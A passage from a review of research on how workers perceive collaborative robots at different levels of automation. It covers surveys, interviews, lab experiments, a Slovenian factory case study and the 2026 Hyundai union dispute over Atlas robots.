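The robot's level of autonomy did not significantly change how many positive or negative thoughts students listed about it. On average, they listed 3.21 positive and 3.45 negative thoughts about the more autonomous robot, and 2.99 positive and 3.64 negative thoughts about the less autonomous one. Ambivalence scores were also similar, at 2.02 for the more autonomous robot and 2.12 for the other.

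The students also rated how conflicted they felt, since people can hold opposing views without being troubled by them. The average was higher for the more autonomous robot (4.27 compared with 3.96 out of 7). Stapels and Eyssel report this difference as significant (p = 0.018), but not after allowing for technology commitment, which is how readily people take to new technology and how competent they feel with it (p = 0.078). But the first p-value appears to come from a test of autonomy and technology commitment together. Comparing the two averages on their own gives a p-value of about 0.09, so autonomy may have had no effect even before allowing for technology commitment.

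This doesn't rule out the appraisal account, because the two robots were too similar. Students rated the supposedly autonomous robot's autonomy at 4.55 out of 7 and the other's at 4.18. Although the description mentioned independent movement and planning, the robot in the scene still asked before it played anything, which is level 5. The difference between the robots therefore resembles the difference between the gearbox station's first two settings, and provides little evidence about attitudes to a robot that acts without approval.

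Students found the more autonomous robot more likeable (5.18 compared with 4.76), possibly because offering to play music seems more polite than waiting for an order. They did not trust it any more or less, and were no more willing to live with it.

Participants' own lists of thoughts contain few fears like those the autonomous robots in the 2017 video might inspire. Among the negative thoughts, privacy and data security came up 143 times and losing one's own autonomy, for example by depending on the robot, 81 times. Only 22 entries concerned realistic threats such as the "danger of becoming autonomous". Questionnaire items about whether robots threaten humanity may therefore measure a worry that people agree with when prompted but seldom raise on their own.

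### How a news article changes people's views

People who have never encountered a cobot probably get some of their ideas about cobots from the news. Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026), in *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested how much a single article affects those ideas. Their 1,151 participants were representative of the German working population in age and gender. Each participant read one of six invented newspaper articles about robots in production, which were either positive or negative and concerned jobs, safety or autonomy.

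Both articles on autonomy described autonomous robots, but with opposite effects on workers. In the positive one, robots took over monotonous tasks and gave people more freedom for creative work. In the negative one, they interfered with workers' decisions, controlled the pace of work and monitored people excessively.

Participants then rated cobots in general. The table shows their average ratings, converted to percentages of the scale.

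| Rating of cobots | After a negative article | After a positive article |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 55.8% | 61.4% |
| Benefits | 62.8% | 64.8% |
| Overall value | 56.8% | 60.0% |

The paper labels the safety row "perceived risks" and describes it as higher after negative articles, but the answers to individual questions show that higher scores meant greater perceived safety. The articles affected this rating most, by roughly a third of a standard deviation, which is modest but notable given that participants read only a few sentences about robots they had never seen. Overall ratings did not differ significantly between articles about jobs, safety and autonomy, so the study provides no evidence that people worry more about workers' autonomy than about their jobs.

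Brauner and colleagues also conclude that after a negative article, people who see more risk give less weight to benefits, so that risk can become a "dealbreaker". The mislabelled score seems to reverse this conclusion. Their equation reproduces the average value ratings only if the score stands for safety, which would mean that benefits mattered more to people who thought cobots were less safe. For someone who rated safety at 40%, a benefit rating ten points higher went with a value rating about 5.0 points higher, compared with 3.7 points for someone who rated safety at 80%. This pattern did not appear after positive articles.

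The data suggest that worried workers would still take a cobot's benefits into account, although an employer who relied on the published conclusion might see no point in explaining those benefits to them. The data don't show that explaining the benefits would persuade them to accept the cobot, because the researchers did not vary the benefits separately from the risks.

### Robots as tools and as colleagues

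People seem more comfortable with a robot when they think of it as equipment rather than as a colleague. In *Affective Attitudes Toward Robots at Work* (2022), Savela, Latikka and colleagues surveyed the same 830 workers in Finland four times between autumn 2019 and spring 2021. They asked the workers to rate, from 1 to 7, how comfortable they would feel using a robot as work equipment and having one as a colleague. Average comfort rose from 3.64 to 4.07 for equipment and from 3.09 to 3.53 for a colleague, and the gap stayed at around 0.6 points throughout.

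The gap could reflect unease about autonomy, since a colleague presumably acts without waiting for commands. But the questions didn't mention autonomy, and some people may have found it odd to call a machine a colleague. A survey would have to describe robots at several levels of automation in each role to separate these explanations.

Workers who rated themselves as more effective in their jobs were less positive about introducing robots, and people became more positive as they grew more cynical about their work. Skilled and satisfied workers may have more to lose when a robot takes over part of the job, which would explain both findings. At the gearbox station, the person who knows most about assembly might be both the hardest to persuade and the best able to catch the cobot's mistakes.

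The share of workers who had ever used or interacted with a robot grew from 39% to 55% during the study. Workers who gained experience with robots tended to have a more positive attitude towards them, even after the analysis allowed for the pandemic, which itself made people more favourable. However, workers who were already becoming more positive about robots may have been more likely to seek them out.

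People who know cobots well can be comfortable with them. *Integrating collaborative robots in manufacturing, logistics, and agriculture* (Pietrantoni, Favilla and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 31 experts in nine European countries. Most were technical managers and specialists, and all had worked with or near cobots in the previous five years. On five-point scales, they rated the safety of cobots at 3.9 and how safe they felt working with them at 3.7, and reported hardly any fear (1.39).

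The experts trusted cobots most to do exactly as instructed (4.10) and trusted them less to be good teammates (below 3.30). This resembles the Finnish workers' preference for robots as equipment. The expert survey did not vary the level of automation either.

The experts seemed less worried about jobs in their ratings than in their written comments. Their average agreement that cobots take away jobs was only 2.13, but when they commented on proposed uses in car assembly, warehouses and vineyards, they raised job losses for people in repetitive and low-paid work. Managers and engineers can recognise that risk without facing it, so their comfort is a poor guide to the feelings of the people who would work beside the cobots.

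### How much help and control people want

Pietrantoni and colleagues mention a study that comes closer to comparing levels of automation. In *Studying Worker Perceptions on Safety, Autonomy, and Job Security in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Kaur, Banerjee and Banerjee (2023) compared robots that help only as needed with robots that intervene fully and robots that stand off. Workers viewed the as-needed robots more favourably, particularly for the workers' own autonomy and job security. This appears to be the survey on as-needed help that Glawe and colleagues included in their review of autonomy and agency.

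This isn't strong evidence for a middle level of automation, because a robot that helps as needed isn't necessarily less automated than one that helps all the time. The worker keeps control if they decide when to call the cobot, but a cobot that makes this decision has to watch the worker and judge whether they are struggling, which automates more of the task than repeating the same help every time. Both cobots would provide the same amount of help, but the second might feel like a supervisor. The phrase "as needed" also makes the option more appealing, because few people would ask for help they don't need. In a real trial, the cobot would sometimes misjudge the need, and workers' opinions of it would depend on how often this happened.

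How much control people want may also depend on what could go wrong. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people aged 18 to 34 to imagine using a household robot in four ways: fully autonomous, learning from the user's demonstrations, with its movements controlled by a remote professional, or with its movements controlled by the user. Participants gave more priority to their own control in high-stakes tasks, such as preparing a snack for a child with allergies, than in low-risk chores.

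People's sense of control depended more on who operated or programmed the robot than on whether it ran without commands. On a five-point scale, they felt about 0.9 points less control over the robot they had taught than over the one they steered themselves. The drop was about 2.0 points for the robot that a professional operated and 1.9 for the fully autonomous robot, which the manufacturer had programmed. These robots were also imagined, and a home differs from a factory, but the result suggests testing whether workers feel more in control of a cobot they have taught than of one running an engineer's program, when both do the same work.

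Promising workers a general say over technology may improve their attitudes less than giving them direct control of a robot. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024), a survey of more than 9,000 workers in several countries, found that people were more positive than negative about the effects of new technology on their safety and autonomy. In an experiment within the survey, the prospect of financial incentives improved attitudes to automation, but the prospect of more say in how new technologies are used had no significant effect. This seems to conflict with the evidence that people like to control a robot, but the survey covered automation and new technologies in general. Being consulted about a company's technology is also much less immediate than having a button that makes the arm wait, and workers may doubt that management would listen.

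### Whether beliefs about imagined robots matter

One objection to all these studies is that they measure what people believe about robots in general. The 2017 video study's threat questions were explicitly about robots in general, VIVA did not yet exist, and a short article was enough to change how safe cobots seemed. Imagining a cobot also leaves out much of what affects people who work with one. Someone reading a description of the cobot that raised students' heart rates in the experiment by Pollak and colleagues might underestimate or overestimate how much they would mind working with it.

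Stapels and Eyssel's findings partly support the common argument that workers form opinions of robots before they have any experience with them, and that those opinions affect whether they agree to try one. Students who felt more conflicted about the robot VIVA were less willing to live with it, and each extra point on the seven-point scale multiplied the odds of refusal by about 1.45. But they were not significantly less willing to meet it in another study. Overall, 74% would meet the robot and only 26% would live with it. Mixed feelings may therefore discourage people from committing to a robot more than from trying one.

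Students risk very little by volunteering for a study, though, and both answers were only stated intentions. A factory worker might refuse even a trial for fear that its success would lead to job losses. Many workers can't refuse, but their beliefs could still matter if the company asks for volunteers, a union negotiates over the cobot, or workers ask to transfer to another station.

Knowing that workers worry about their jobs, or would rather have a tool than a colleague, is therefore useful to an employer planning a first trial. The same answers are much weaker evidence about which setting to use once the cobot is on the bench. Researchers could check how much weaker by asking workers to rank written descriptions of the three gearbox settings, giving them a week with each, and asking them to rank the settings again. If the two rankings usually agreed, a cheap survey could replace some of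 the trials. If workers often changed their minds, employers would need to let them use a cobot before asking which setting they want.

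## Interviews and studies in workplaces

In an interview, workers can describe what a robot would do in their own job and how much they would let it decide. Researchers who visit workplaces also see things that are missing from laboratory experiments, such as a dispute with management. But these studies are small, and few participants had worked with a robot that made many decisions.

### What workers would let a robot decide

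Lukas Retzer and Cornelia Niessen interviewed 20 German workers in 2024 for *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*. Ten worked in care homes, five in hospitality and five at an engineering firm that builds prototypes. Their average age was 41, and none had relevant experience of working with robots. The interviewers asked people about their daily tasks, then had them imagine step by step how a robot would do one of them. They then asked how independent the robot should be, so people had a particular job in mind when they answered.

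Retzer and Niessen sorted the answers by stage of automation and matched them to the ten levels. The answers covered the whole scale for gathering information, analysing it and choosing an action. Care workers wanted the least automation on average. One described giving the robot an order, getting a report back and then giving the next order. A manufacturing worker said, "The more autonomous, the better." Hospitality workers discussed the subject less and avoided both extremes.

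People agreed more about how a robot should carry out a task once someone had chosen it. In manufacturing and care, their answers clustered around level 8, at which the robot does the work and informs the person only if asked. Even the strictest participants would give the robot some freedom at this stage, as long as a person had chosen the task. This fits the research on oversight, which suggests that people are better prepared to take over if they keep some role in choosing actions.

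But level 8 also makes oversight awkward, because the worker has to know when to ask. If a cobot seats a bearing upside down and carries on as normal, the worker has no reason to ask.

It's also not clear that the workers wanted so little information. To illustrate the preference for level 8, the paper quotes a manufacturing worker who would let a robot take the initiative but said "everything has to stay within the box". This limits what the robot may do, not how much it reports, so it fits level 7, at which the robot always informs the person, just as well. Care workers also wanted an alarm for emergencies and a reliable record of everything the robot had done during a shift. A cobot could satisfy these wishes by working quietly, keeping a log and interrupting only when it detects a problem, though somebody would still have to check for faults it misses.

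Retzer and Niessen suggest presenting the choice to workers as a compromise between control with interruptions and an uninterrupted workflow. This framing is easy to understand, but it omits the risk that workers who are never interrupted will lose track of the task. People might choose less automation if they knew about that risk.

The researchers assigned the levels of automation based on the participants' own descriptions of what they wanted. Other researchers independently coded 40% of the material and agreed well with the original coding, but this check appears to cover how the statements were sorted into topics, not which level each one received. All five manufacturing workers came from one firm that had never laid anyone off because of automation, which may have made it easier for them to welcome an autonomous robot.

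Five people are also too few to show how common a view is. Even if the researchers had picked them at random from similar workers and all five had agreed, as few as about half of such workers might share the view. Interviews like these are better for finding preferences and the reasons people give for them. The preference may also change with experience. Retzer and Niessen cite research in which experienced workers seemed to expect less reliability from robots and even welcomed occasional failures.

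### Increasing automation as the robot proves itself

Some participants wanted the level of automation to rise over time. One manufacturing worker wanted people to be involved in everything at first, and the robot to get more freedom once they had seen it do well. Under this approach, the worker at the gearbox station would start by approving each step. After a long enough run without faults, the worker would switch to the third setting, in which the cobot acts without approval. If reactance theory is right, the worker should resist the change less because they chose it.

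The difficulty is knowing how long the run should be. Suppose the cobot seats one bearing in 500 upside down, and each bearing is independent of the others. The probability that it gets *n* bearings in a row right is:

(499/500)ⁿ

A cobot that gets one bearing in 500 wrong has about a 90% chance of fitting 50 bearings without a mistake, a 37% chance for 500, and a 5% chance for 1,500. A worker who switches after 50 good gearboxes, each with one bearing, has therefore learned very little about a fault this rare. The same 50 gearboxes would probably have exposed a cobot that gets one bearing in 20 wrong, since its chance of a perfect run is only about 8%. A short trial can rule out a cobot that often makes mistakes, but it can't show that a more reliable one no longer needs checking.

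The calculation also assumes that the worker notices every fault, which becomes less likely the longer the robot works without an apparent fault. Good results with one kind of gearbox are also weak evidence of how the robot will perform with another. A sensible version of this scheme would use inspection results instead of the worker's impression and return to the lower setting whenever the parts or the software change.

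Who decides to raise the level of automation also matters. The manufacturing worker imagined people convincing themselves that the robot was ready. If a manager raised the level to increase output, workers might feel that the company had taken away their control, even if the cobot's record was excellent.

### When people can change the cobot themselves

*Operators and their human–robot interdependencies*, by Milan Wolffgramm and colleagues, tested what people do when they can adjust a cobot. One of its three groups was the 15 cobot operators whose situation awareness was described in the discussion of oversight. All 40 participants, including the operators, were Dutch students in a simulated factory, and most were on technical courses.

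Each student first assembled five computer keyboards by hand, then assembled the same five with a cobot. The student had to place 40 keys correctly on each keyboard within seven and a half minutes. The cobot could fetch the empty keyboard, scan its barcode, lay out the keys in order and inspect the result. The first of three groups could only pause the cobot. The second could also change its speed and take tasks back from it, and the third could change its program as well.

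To test whether people relied on the cobot too much, the researchers programmed it to bring some wrong keys, which participants were supposed to leave alone.

| Result | Could only pause the cobot | Could also change speed and tasks | Could also change the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboards made faster than by hand | 16 of 75 | 28 of 64 | 21 of 59 |
| Change in number of keyboards finished on time without errors | +3 | 0 | −4 |
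| People who passed all parts of the situation awareness test | 9 of 15 | 5 of 13 | 8 of 12 |
| People who handled most of the planted faults correctly | 6 of 15 | 4 of 11 | 8 of 11 |

In every group, most keyboards took longer with the cobot than by hand, even though people had practised before using it. The third group had the most say but did worse than the second, so Wolffgramm and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that productivity improved strongly when people had more say.

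People's choices about how to use the cobot are more informative. In the two groups that could take tasks back, the cobot did fewer than its four tasks for 75 of the 110 keyboards where the researchers could tell. People often fetched the keyboard and scanned the barcode themselves, because they thought they were quicker, and left the cobot to lay out the keys and inspect the result. Nearly everyone who could change the cobot's speed increased it. So these people preferred a cobot that did less of the work, but faster. However, they had a deadline for every keyboard, so they were probably choosing what they expected to be quickest, which may not be what they would want for a whole shift.

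People in the second group, who controlled the cobot's pace, sped it up beyond what was comfortable. They then had to catch up with it and paid little attention to what else was happening. They did worst of the three groups on situation awareness and planted faults. In the experiments on pacing, people generally felt better when they controlled the timing, but this group's results suggest that they may not oversee the robot any better, at least when they have a target to meet.

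The third group's good result with the planted faults is partly misleading. Some participants deleted the instruction to collect the wrong keys, so the cobot stopped bringing them and later checks were easy to pass. Removing the cause of an error is arguably the best oversight, but the score isn't evidence that these people were watching more closely. The groups are also small enough for chance to explain the differences (p is about 0.13 for the first and third groups on planted faults).

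Being able to reprogram a cobot has its own risks. Half of the third group changed the program, often with help from an assistant. Two people who did so alone ended up with a cobot that missed keys or stopped in unexpected places. Six others left the program unchanged because they felt short of time, and a factory worker with a daily quota might do the same.

People who could only pause the cobot felt much less autonomy than when they worked by hand, and ten of the 15 said this one option was too limited. The third group had more settings to choose from, but these did not fully make up for having to work around a machine. Many people in that group also felt less autonomy than when they worked by hand, although their answers varied widely.

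### Getting used to a cobot in a factory

Workplace studies can show how workers feel about a cobot after months of use, which 45-minute sessions with students can't. EU-OSHA's *Collaborative robot lifting parts in an automotive and industrial supplier (ID1)* describes how acceptance changed at a factory in Slovenia that had installed its first cobot. The arm lifts parts weighing 2.5 to 3.5 kilograms 600 to 700 times a day, a total of about 1.5 to 2.5 tonnes. It holds each part still while a worker inspects it, and moves the part to a pallet only when the worker tells it to.

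In the terms used for the gearbox station, this cobot has a high level of automation for carrying out actions and a low level for choosing them. It follows a fixed program that operators can't adjust, and the company made using the cobot mandatory.

Workers were reluctant to accept the cobot at first, largely because they feared losing their jobs. Some also feared it would hurt them. The company told them that nobody would be replaced and trained them to use the cobot safely, but neither step fully removed their concerns. The people EU-OSHA interviewed said that using the cobot helped most. Operators later described it as helpful, noticed the physical relief and reported no fear. They also asked to learn how to deal with its errors, and some qualified to check it and fix malfunctions.

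The case study also links workers' early aversion to the cobot with a few cases in the first phase when they did not supervise it correctly. People who resent having to use a machine may fail to watch it carefully, although most research on oversight concerns people who trust a machine too much.

The evidence for the change in attitude is informal. EU-OSHA's researchers held up to five interviews, which could include managers and engineers as well as operators. The company collected feedback through conversations between workers and supervisors. Nobody measured acceptance before and after. Workers who must use a machine may also hesitate to tell a supervisor that they still dislike it.

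Workers also gained experience and training, did less work with their backs and arms, and did not see the job losses they had feared. Any of these changes could have improved their opinion. The cobot's level of automation stayed the same, so the case can't show whether they would have got used to one that also chose its own actions. Still, it shows that strong initial doubts can fade, so surveying workers in the first week could mislead an employer.

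The interviewees disagreed somewhat about workload. One thought workers were less stressed because they had more time for each inspection. The automation engineers noticed that workers now switched between more tasks, which may have increased their overall workload.

Workload could also limit how much people benefit from a cobot that works well. Paliga (2023), in *The Relationships of Human-Cobot Interaction Fluency with Job Performance and Job Satisfaction*, surveyed 200 cobot operators on factory floors. Operators who said they worked smoothly with the cobot were more satisfied and performed better, but these links were weaker for people with heavier workloads. The survey was conducted only once and did not compare levels of automation. People who like their jobs may also be more inclined to describe the cobot as easy to work with.

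### Distrust of the employer

Workers may judge a robot partly by who brought it in. *The Social Triad Model* (Cameron, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to run the same robot task in three places. Participants guided a robot arm by hand until it was over a bolt in a narrow tube. The arm then adjusted its position and pulled the bolt out with a magnet.

At a university, staff and students volunteered readily and had few concerns. At a manufacturing firm without a union, workers were much more negative before they had tried the robot. Some hoped that taking part would help them keep their jobs, while others feared that the firm would use a poor result to decide who to make redundant. The researchers held workshops in which workers discussed how robots could make their jobs safer and helped to design materials for the study. They also promised that managers would see only combined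 results. Workers then became willing to take part, even though the robot and the task had not changed.

The study never took place at the third site, an aerospace firm where the union was already in a dispute with management over automation. Workers dismissed the researchers' assurances of independence. Managers did not think similar workshops were achievable and worried, probably reasonably, that workers' answers would reflect their feelings about the firm more than about the robot.

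From this, Cameron and colleagues argue that trust in a robot involves three parties: the person using it, the robot, and whoever deploys it. A separate workshop on care robots produced similar results. Its 11 participants liked the idea of confiding in a robot that would not judge them, but became warier when they considered that a manager might access the information it held.

A low trust score in a factory may reflect workers' views of management more than their views of the cobot. If workers trust a cobot less after the company raises its level of automation, they may doubt that it can do the extra work, or they may suspect that the company is preparing to cut jobs. Researchers can't distinguish these reasons with the usual questionnaires, which cover only the robot.

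The model is still untested. The firms differed in much more than whether workers trusted management, and the workshops also taught people about cobots, which could have reassured them by itself. But one site can be enough to disprove a general claim, and the firm without a union shows that workers' willingness to work with a robot can change a lot while its level of automation stays the same.

### Hyundai's union and humanoid robots

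In 2026, robots became part of a pay dispute at Hyundai Motor in South Korea. Hyundai owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics and plans to use the company's humanoid robot, Atlas, at a factory in Georgia in the US from 2028, then at other sites. The group intends to use about 25,000 Atlas robots on Hyundai and Kia production lines around the world, according to *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (Lee, 2026).

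In June, more than 86% of the Hyundai Motor union's roughly 40,000 members voted for a strike. Lee (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* that the union wanted explicit guarantees that AI and other new technology would not eliminate jobs or worsen working conditions. The union also wanted a bonus worth 30% of the previous year's net profit.

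Members of Hyundai Motor's union stopped work for a total of 60 hours in July and August, including the union's first full-day strike in ten years. The company and union then reached a deal that raised pay and included a plan to hire 500 technical workers by the end of 2028. On job security and AI, they agreed only to discuss employment when the company introduces new businesses, according to AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026). The company also promised to share information about new projects and said both sides considered robotics essential to its future, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). Kia's management and union signed a separate agreement to respond together to changes in the industry and try to make jobs more stable by making the company more competitive, according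 to 홍 (2026), in *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'*.

The union asked for a guarantee but received a commitment to talk. None of the reported terms limits what a robot may decide or requires a worker to approve its actions. The union's demands, as reported in the press, did not include a ban on robots.

About 62% of the members who voted approved the Hyundai deal. They were voting on a whole package, so the result doesn't show what they thought of the robots. *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원* (최, 2026) lists the main disputes as pay and bonuses, the reinstatement of dismissed workers, and the retirement age. Robots may have mattered less to the strike than June coverage suggested.

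The members also had no experience of what they were objecting to, since Atlas won't reach even the American factory until 2028. If it replaces everyone at a workstation, it won't be a collaborative robot there.

### Separating job loss from the level of automation

Workers in Slovenia feared for their jobs, as did those in the Hyundai dispute, even though the Slovenian cobot followed a fixed program and waited for a person's decision on every part. Keeping a cobot's level of automation low in choosing actions does not prevent this fear, because the number of jobs depends more on how much human work the robot replaces. The Hyundai dispute is therefore weak evidence that workers reject robots for being highly automated.

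Suppose a company has four gearbox stations, each with one worker. It installs robot arms that do all the assembly but need approval for every step. If each gearbox takes ten minutes to build and two minutes of a worker's time to approve, one person can run all four stations, and three jobs disappear. The company could instead install cobots that fetch and hold parts without approval, while people still fit the parts. These cobots make more decisions than the arms, but every station still needs a worker.

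The objections that workers raised in the interviews and at the manufacturing firms need different responses.

| Objection | Would a cobot that decides less help? | What else might help |
|---|---|---|
| It will take my job | Not necessarily | A guarantee of employment |
| I will lose my skills | Yes, if I still make the skilled decisions | Regular work by hand |
| It might hit me | Only if it also moves more slowly or predictably | Training and time beside it |
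| Managers will use my results against me | No | Limits on who sees the data |

These objections can also reinforce each other. A worker who loses skills becomes easier to replace, and a cobot that needs less supervision makes a promise of secure jobs harder to believe. Even workers whose jobs are guaranteed may dislike spending the day watching a robot arm.

Interviewees at the Slovenian factory mentioned a long-term goal of automating all physical work and leaving people only inspection. They thought AI might eventually take over inspection too. Workers there could reasonably like their current cobot and still worry about future ones.
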